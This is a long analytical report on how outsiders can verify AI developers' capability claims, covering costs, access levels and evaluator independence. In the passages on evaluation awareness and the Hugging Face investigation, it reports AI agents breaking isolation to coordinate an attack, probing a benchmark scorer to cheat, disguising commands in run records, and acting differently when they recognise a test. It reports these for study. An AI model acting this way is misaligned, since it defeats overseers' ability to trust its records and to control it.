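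The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows why claims that a model lacks a capability need care. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure did not show whether it could attack such equipment. A few weeks later, a checkpoint with the same name completed the range. If a developer wants outsiders to be able to test a claim, it has to state which checkpoint the claim is about, and an outsider who disputes the claim needs to test that checkpoint.

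### Which claims the challengers changed

| Claim | Evidence from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found serious flaws that people had missed for decades | Maintainers patched the published examples | Stands |
| Only a restricted model can find such flaws, as many readers inferred | Fort and Vidoc Security found some of them with public models | Much weaker |
| There are thousands more serious flaws | Outsiders had almost nothing to examine in April | Neither confirmed nor refuted by the challengers |
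| Mythos Preview is far better at developing exploits | Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of trend | Stands, with a wide margin of error |
| Mythos Preview can attack a network without human help | AISI confirmed this for small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered | Stands for those networks only |

The challengers' main success was against the inference, drawn from Anthropic's claims, that restricting one model keeps attackers from using AI to find flaws. It doesn't if public models can find many of the same ones. But Anthropic's case for the restriction never depended only on the model's ability to find flaws. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the team had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for the limited release.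 AISLE's models described how an attack might work, but neither AISLE nor Vidoc had a model build and run one.

Outsiders could challenge Anthropic's claims because Anthropic had named some patched flaws and described its scaffold. The affected software is also open source, so anyone could download the vulnerable version and the fix. AISLE then published its transcripts, and Brower needed only the patched function and a freely available model to show the problem with AISLE's test. The challenge to AISLE took days, whereas outsiders had to wait months for the documents behind Anthropic's hashes.

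Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to its models, and news that one is dangerously capable also advertises it. AISLE's conclusion that the system matters more than the model was a sales argument for its own system, and in November 2026 it announced that Cohere, a model developer, had acquired it. Vidoc ends its report by offering its product. These interests don't make any of the results false, but they are a reason to give more weight to judgements by curl's maintainers and AISI, and to claims that come with files a reader can open.

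### Biology, where outsiders can't see the tasks

Publishing a software flaw becomes fairly safe once most users have installed the patch. Biological weapons have no equivalent of a patch, so a test that asks for hazardous steps stays hazardous. An outsider who doubts a developer's verdict on biological capabilities therefore can't do what Brower did. The best alternative is to give novices a harmless project that needs similar skills and measure whether a model helps them. Researchers call such help uplift.

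Hong and colleagues published the most direct trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks represented part of the work of producing a virus. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made novices worse, and it is only weak evidence that they didn't help. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The group with models also did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated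 that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

Written and computer-based tests have found much larger effects. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with access to the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those written without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on these tasks as novices with only the internet.

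These results don't contradict each other, because a person can write a better plan and still contaminate every sample. The dispute is about which kind of test is closer to the threat. Someone who thinks hands-on skill is the main obstacle for a novice will give more weight to Hong and colleagues. Someone who worries about a trained biologist lacking one piece of specialist knowledge will give more weight to the written tests, and won't be reassured by a trial on novices. The models in the laboratory trial are also old by now, and as of October 2026 no comparable trial with that year's models appears to have been published.

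Anthropic uses two thresholds that reflect this difference. CB-1 concerns known chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes evaluations for both. In May 2025, Anthropic had already applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution under a threshold close to CB-1, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. For CB-2, it has made absence claims. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

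The two statements are compatible, because a model could give significant help with known weapons and no help with novel ones. But an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had misclassified the model. Hong and colleagues' trial isn't evidence about CB-2, because it tested novices on established methods. A relevant trial would need to test whether experts can do something new and dangerous, and very few people could run that safely or get permission to publish it.

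### What could overturn a precautionary declaration?

In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Three months earlier, it had placed o3 just below that level without explaining where the threshold was. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new system and how much from a more cautious reading of similar evidence.

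Hong and colleagues' trial does not refute the rating, although it used models from the same period and found no significant benefit. The trial left open a near-doubling of success, and the rating was based on that kind of doubt. If novices succeed 6.6% of the time and a model makes no difference, a trial would need about 220 people in each group, almost three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Even then, the result would apply only to the tested models, used as those novices used them.

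GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating became easier to dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI went from saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability to declaring that the model had reached that threshold. Critics could then ask whether the systems the model attacked were well defended, or whether a person had helped at some stage. But answering those questions requires run records or access to the full model, and most outsiders had neither.

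The case for precaution is that one of the two possible mistakes would do much more harm than the other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 99 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. Precaution then has the lower expected harm whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Under these assumptions, a developer would be right to declare a model High even if it thought the danger quite unlikely, and a critic who lowered the estimated chance from 20% to 5% shouldn't change the decision.

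The objection is that nobody can contest a claim that comes without a test. For almost any strong model, the developer can say that a capability can't be ruled out, and the developer decides when the doubt is large enough to matter. False alarms also harm other people. *Code-Augur* was designed partly as an alternative because Mythos was restricted and the guardrails on the released Fable model blocked security research. Schneier on Security objected that Anthropic alone was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first.

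Weighing the consequences can justify acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't excuse a developer from saying what would change its decision. A developer can act on a 5% chance of disaster and still publish that estimate, the consequences it assumed, and the result that would make it lift the safeguards. For the biology rating, that result might be a trial of 440 novices showing that the model less than doubles the success rate. Few critics could afford to run such a trial, but they would know what evidence they needed.

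## What it costs to re-examine an evaluation

Outsiders who check a capability claim have to pay for computing, which includes the tokens the model reads and writes and the machines the test runs on. They also need experts to set up software, check tasks and read run records. Some tests require human participants, such as the 153 novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Outsiders may also need permission to use the model, and then have to wait for long runs to finish.

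The main cost depends on which layer is in dispute, because anyone who changes a layer has to repeat the ones after it.

| Check | What the outsider repeats | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the threshold rule | The step from score to verdict | Expert labour |
| Replace the scoring script or judge model | Scoring and aggregation, on stored outputs | A little computing, and experts to validate a new judge |
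| Look for faults in run records | Nothing, unless a fault turns up | Expert labour, or computing if a model does the reading |
| Repair a faulty task | The runs on that task, then scoring and aggregation | Expert labour |
| Change the prompt, scaffold or token budget | Every run, then scoring and aggregation | Computing |
| Measure how much the model helps people | The whole trial | Human participants and waiting time |

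### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

None of the eight agent-benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited disclosed what its runs cost. By contrast, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 a run.

Costs varied widely around that average. Running a model on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost $13 on average, compared with over $450 on Online-Mind2Web. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because it expected to spend about $20,000. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a separate $22,000 experiment in which the cost of identical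 tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

The $40,000 covers computing but not labour. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built a common harness, which cut the time to hours. They also ran the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, reducing the time to run them from weeks to hours.

They released all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and searched some of them with Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour described in a rubric. On three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. Docent also showed that a scaffold for τ-bench included real test questions among its worked examples. The team had already paid for those runs and had to throw out the results. They might have saved the money by first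 reading a few logs from a small trial.

These are 2025 prices for 2025 models. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has paused adding new models to concentrate on measuring agents' reliability. It also lists one of its nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench, as solved. Claude Opus 4.5, using the Claude Code scaffold, scored 77.8% on it under automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grades, a difference of about eight tasks out of 45. The run cost $87, while the best result with the older scaffold was 51.1% and cost $412.

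Other tests have become much more expensive. According to Hugging Face, running a frontier model once on GAIA, another of the nine benchmarks, costs up to $2,829. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness cost about $26,000, nearly two-thirds of what the entire leaderboard cost in 2025.

### When one attempt costs $300

Costs rise further when a task takes days. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. If every attempt reaches the spending limit, the benchmark costs $20,400 per model.

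GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Astra eventually solved five problems, but the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

A single attempt can be unreliable. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, but solved problem 548 in one of three. An outsider who paid for one attempt at problem 548 could easily have seen it fail and wrongly doubted Epoch AI's result. Anyone with the proof can confirm a solution using Lean's checker, without running Astra again. Failures are harder to re-examine. Epoch AI made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and a critic who thinks Astra could solve one of them with a better scaffold has to pay for new runs.

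Machine-checkable answers also save expert labour. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) compares its benchmark with First Proof, which accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In one round, First Proof needed a pool of thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The organisers have to repeat that work for every new system.

Stored records let Adamczewski and Bloom correct a costly mistake without running anything again. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when they tested it, so their software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that had supposedly stopped at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated each attempt's cost from its token counts and disallowed one solution that had cost $405. (At those prices, the 68 attempts must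 have cost about $37,000. The roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI gives for the benchmark run matches the intended limit.)

The researchers acknowledge a gap in the correction. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget display still showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently with an accurate display, and only new runs could show whether it would have.

### A worked example

An outsider might want to check how well one model attacks a simulated network like The Last Ones, with the same 100-million-token budget AISI used. If tokens cost $5 per million, averaged over what the model reads and writes, each attempt would cost $500.

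| Check | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts with one scaffold | 1 billion | $5,000 |
| Ten attempts with each of three scaffolds | 3 billion | $15,000 |
| A new judge model on the 30 stored records | 30 million | $150 |
| 300 attempts with one scaffold | 30 billion | $150,000 |

The judge costs so little because no attack has to be rerun. The $150 estimate is based on each record containing 1 million tokens of distinct text. The model processed far more, 100 million tokens, because a scaffold typically resends much of the history with every call. If the new scoring rule were a script instead of a judge model, the computing would cost almost nothing.

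The last row is for someone who wants to support a claim that a model lacks a capability, because ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 straight failures. Those 300 attempts cost thirty times as much as ten and still cover only one scaffold on one network.

The example leaves out the machines that simulate the network and the engineers who build it, adapt the scaffolds and deal with crashed runs. It also leaves out experts to validate the new judge, comparisons with other models, and any fee for access. The assumed token price could also be much too low or too high. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's totals work out at about $16 per million tokens, partly because Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens. At $16, the ten attempts would cost $16,000. But some providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, which could cut the bill for an agent that keeps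 rereading its history.

### Why falling prices don't help much

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied how the cost of running benchmarks changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at the time, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed. The benchmarks covered science questions, competition mathematics and programming.

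The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest, most capable models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because developers keep releasing larger models that reason for longer, which more than offsets the savings on each token.

If the $15,000 check above followed these trends, a year later an outsider could test a model of the same ability for $1,500 to $3,000. Testing the newest model would cost between $45,000 and $270,000. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the range is wide and none of the three benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities. The programming estimate is especially uncertain because it uses only 21 price points. The 5-to-10-fold fall applies to models that offered the best performance for their price, and it was smaller by almost half when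 Gundlach and colleagues included all models.

Falling prices also help less than they seem to, because they come largely from newer models that match an older one for less money. An outsider checking a claim about a particular model has to run that model, and its price may not fall. Some prices do, and Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. A cheaper equivalent model is still useful for challenges like Fort's and Vidoc Security's, which concerned whether other models could find the same flaws.

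So an outsider with a fixed budget can check more and more of last year's claims but is less and less able to afford to check the latest model. This is a serious problem if the check is meant to influence a release, because the developer will have made its decision long before the check becomes affordable.

### Spending less on the same question

Sharing logs probably saves the most, because it removes the need to run the model at all. Hardy and colleagues did their entire reliability analysis on results that other people had already paid for. Logs can leak test answers into training data, so Princeton University encrypts the ones it publishes and provides a script to decrypt them. The encryption prevents automated collection while still letting anyone interested read the logs.

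Few outsiders can read thousands of records, but a small random sample is enough to find a common fault. If the fault affects a third of the tasks, a random sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one faulty task, and reading all ten may take only an afternoon. A sample that small would almost certainly miss rare events like those in Anthropic's 141,000 runs.

Outsiders who have to pay for new runs can cut the cost by choosing tasks carefully. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the leaderboard's full set of tests at more than $47,000 and project that a more balanced selection would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, or 83% less than the full set, with a reliability of about 0.71. They assume that adding a benchmark has no set-up cost, but each one might take a person-week without a ready-made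 harness. Their estimates are also for ranking models, so 14 tasks from a benchmark might not be enough to check a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Much of the expert labour goes into installing software, fixing errors and rerunning experiments, which AI agents might do more cheaply. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RECLAIM* on 100 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the central claim and set in advance how close the agent's result had to be to the published number. An outsider with little money could sensibly choose what to rerun the same way.

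Four agents each tried every paper once. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the attempts by tracing each reported number to the run that produced it, and it recalculated results from saved files where necessary. It confirmed 73 of the 400 attempts. The best agent's success rate depended heavily on what the paper's authors had released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
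| Code, data and trained model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The attempts cost $4,835 in total, or about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction. These figures cover the agents' tokens and processor time, but not the grading. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In 63 attempts, the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

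A confirmed reproduction is cheap at $66, but an outsider can learn very little from a failed one, because even the best agent failed on most papers whose authors had released everything. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the accepted range. No person repeated those experiments on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the mismatch.

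The agents' own reports can't safely replace grading either. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader counted only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the grader counted 27. The grader also makes mistakes, though its verdicts matched human graders' fairly well (F1 score of 0.82).

Salunkhe and colleagues didn't use Claude, GPT or Gemini as reproducing agents because they were too expensive, so stronger agents might do better than the ones tested. They also excluded papers that depend on paid access to a model, which rules out most tests of the leading commercial models. Agents can rerun a small open experiment for $12, but they haven't yet shown that they can re-examine a developer's cyber evaluation.

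### Costs that money cannot remove

Even with unlimited funds, an outsider can't run a checkpoint that the developer has retired. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, so the outsider may not even know the checkpoint is gone.

Withheld tasks are a similar obstacle. An outsider can pay experts to write a new biology test, but if the model does better on it, the developer can answer that the new test was easier. Access is sometimes for sale. Epoch AI sells the programs that check answers to another of its mathematics benchmarks, though OpenAI is the only buyer it lists. A developer that considers its tasks too dangerous to share is unlikely to sell them.

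Time can also make a check impossible. By 29 October 2026, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release of proofs. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so a fair comparison with Astra will have to exclude those problems. Money can buy more machines to run attempts in parallel, but it can't necessarily shorten a single attempt. Astra took 84 hours on one of its solutions, longer than a three-day testing window would allow.

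An outsider can then examine only the outputs of the original test, and only if the developer kept them and agrees to share them.

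## Checks by outside evaluators with access to the model

Developers can remove some of these obstacles by letting outside evaluators test a model before release or read the company's internal records. These arrangements differ so much that a reader learns very little from the words "externally tested". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

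### What each level of access allows

With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its outputs, and sometimes its recorded reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. White-box access lets them read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

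Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The right-hand columns of the table show how the levels apply to the layers of an evaluation stack.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints and a helpful-only version; the system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own tests; at least 20 business days | Their own tasks, prompts, scaffolds and token budgets | Whether the developer's score is right; what an attacker who fine-tunes the model could do |
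| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and a detailed description of the developer's methods | Also fine-tuning as a form of elicitation, and inference settings | Whether the developer's scripts did what the description claims |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Also the developer's scoring and threshold rule, and signs of sandbagging inside the model | Whether the records are complete; whether some untried set-up would succeed |

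Evaluators have often had less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, though they accept that the Code is open to interpretation. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short window causes the most trouble when something goes wrong. An 84-hour run, like one of Astra's on the Erdős problems, fits into a week only twice, so evaluators who discover a fault at the end of the first run can repeat it only once. During a long window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different checkpoint from the one the evaluators tested.

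Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need 100 calls to place that rate between about 21% and 39%, whereas one who can read the log-probabilities may get it from a single call. This works for a one-letter answer but doesn't help much with a long hacking run, where the chance of success depends on thousands of words and on how the target machine responds.

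The information a developer gives outside evaluators can be limited. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That rules out a conflict between the two sets of results, but they would also agree if both teams had elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

### The argument over model internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Its best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being in an evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators can't run this experiment with ordinary black-box access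 because it requires editing the model's reasoning while the model works.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, if the model can recognise a test without saying so there. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent method. Its general rule is parity, meaning that outside evaluators get whatever kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

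Apollo Research makes this case about loss of control, where the worry is a deceptive model. For hacking and biology, the argument applies mainly to absence claims, which assume that the model tried. Apollo's own test of GPT-5.5 also found that a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it evaluates models for the leading developers and would be among those receiving the access. The parity rule still seems fair, because a developer that needed activations to reach its verdict can hardly claim that an outsider could check it without them.

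Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and that leaked notes on bypassing a safeguard would be useful to criminals. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and access to activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct part of the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

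Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts, logging what evaluators open and requiring non-disclosure agreements. But a non-disclosure agreement that protects a trade secret can also stop an evaluator from explaining why they disagree with the developer. Charnock and colleagues regard AL2 as clearly achievable already, but not white-box access, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator appeared to have tried it on a closed model. Later practice supports their view of the lower access levels. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

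### Rerun, retest or review

Even with the same access, evaluators can check a claim in three quite different ways.

Outside evaluators can rerun the developer's own test. This catches mistakes in how the developer ran it but repeats any flaw in its design. SecureBio did something close to a rerun in 2025, using its harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test. o3 and o1 scored differently on that version, though they had tied on OpenAI's. An exact rerun would presumably have reproduced the tie, so SecureBio learned more by changing one layer of the evaluation.

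Evaluators can also build an independent test of the same capability. This avoids the design faults of the developer's test, but the two sides may then dispute whether both tests measure the same thing. In September 2026, METR published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had API access for 10 business days, half of what the Code of Practice calls for, and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR states that it wasn't trying to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold, so the evaluation offers a second opinion on the capability but doesn't check Anthropic's verdict.

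The remaining option is to review the developer's records and reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) published such a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Much of the argument rested on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

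Nobody could have found that miscount by testing the model, whatever their level of access. METR had more than the public report to work from. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material carried over from a previous review, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

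Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. This result separates a true conclusion from a bad argument for it, which a rerun or an independent test can't do. The distinction matters for the next model because such later evidence won't exist yet, and the same bad argument might be all there is.

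### What OpenAI wants from outside evaluators

In its May 2026 guidance, which is mostly about independent tests, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing, because each needs a different scaffold. To test what a model can do at its best, evaluators need the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they need a shared set-up, or a few standard ones chosen in advance. To test a claim about safeguards, they need the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

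The guidance also recommends considering the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it over repeated attempts. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $500, an attacker would pay about $25,000 per success. A criminal gang might consider that cheap, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

OpenAI says it shares advice on eliciting its models' best performance, and that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. It doesn't offer access to activations, and its guidance has no procedure for when an evaluator and OpenAI disagree about a result. The guidance's demands on outside tests are reasonable, but few tests will meet all of them, so a developer could use them to dismiss a result it dislikes.

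### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside evaluators applied record review to a much harder case in August 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploit development, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

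The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, but it invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at roughly $400,000, or about ten times what the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost in 2025.

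They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked more than to steal its answers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks, because the benchmark's developers hadn't realised that the flaw involved couldn't be exploited.

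The extra visits added to the findings and also changed them. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They would not have caught the mistake if they had stopped after the two days OpenAI originally planned.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command it ran as a different one. If that rate held for all 1,300 transcripts, about 90 would be affected. All the disguises they saw were small in scale. But the finding affects every audit that relies on run records, because auditors normally check everything else against those records, and here the systems under test had altered some of them.

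The investigators could not check several other things:

- OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.
- They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so their work doesn't confirm it.
- The data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.
- There was far too much text for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

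OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure, because the company still decides whether to invite evaluators back.

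According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and examine whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give similar access. On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first choice, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty would test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk to staff, so they could in principle see the many trial set-ups left out of the final report. Anthropic acknowledged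 that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The choice of Accenture drew attention to its financial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. They were already business partners. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a 2025 agreement to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude, and a security product that Accenture built on Claude in March 2026.

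On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The letter sets three minimum conditions: AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second. Nobody has shown that its pay depends on its findings, but a firm that expects its work with AI companies to grow has reason to stay on good terms with them regardless of its contract terms.

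METR does better on these conditions, since it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are harder to assess than a contract. Published evidence that others can check would make METR's independence less important.

Publication rights were the main difficulty in the negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, cites a Reuters finding that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms for METR that were more generous. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's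 risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio began, need the company's approval to publish. The developer also decides whether to give access at all. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, which until then had always taken part in testing the company's models before release.

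### A disagreement in public

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the first substantial test of what an outsider could publish. METR conducted the study from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement that predates the embedded evaluators. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times.

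METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check little of it. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a serious reason, but the public mostly can't audit the claim as METR did and has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

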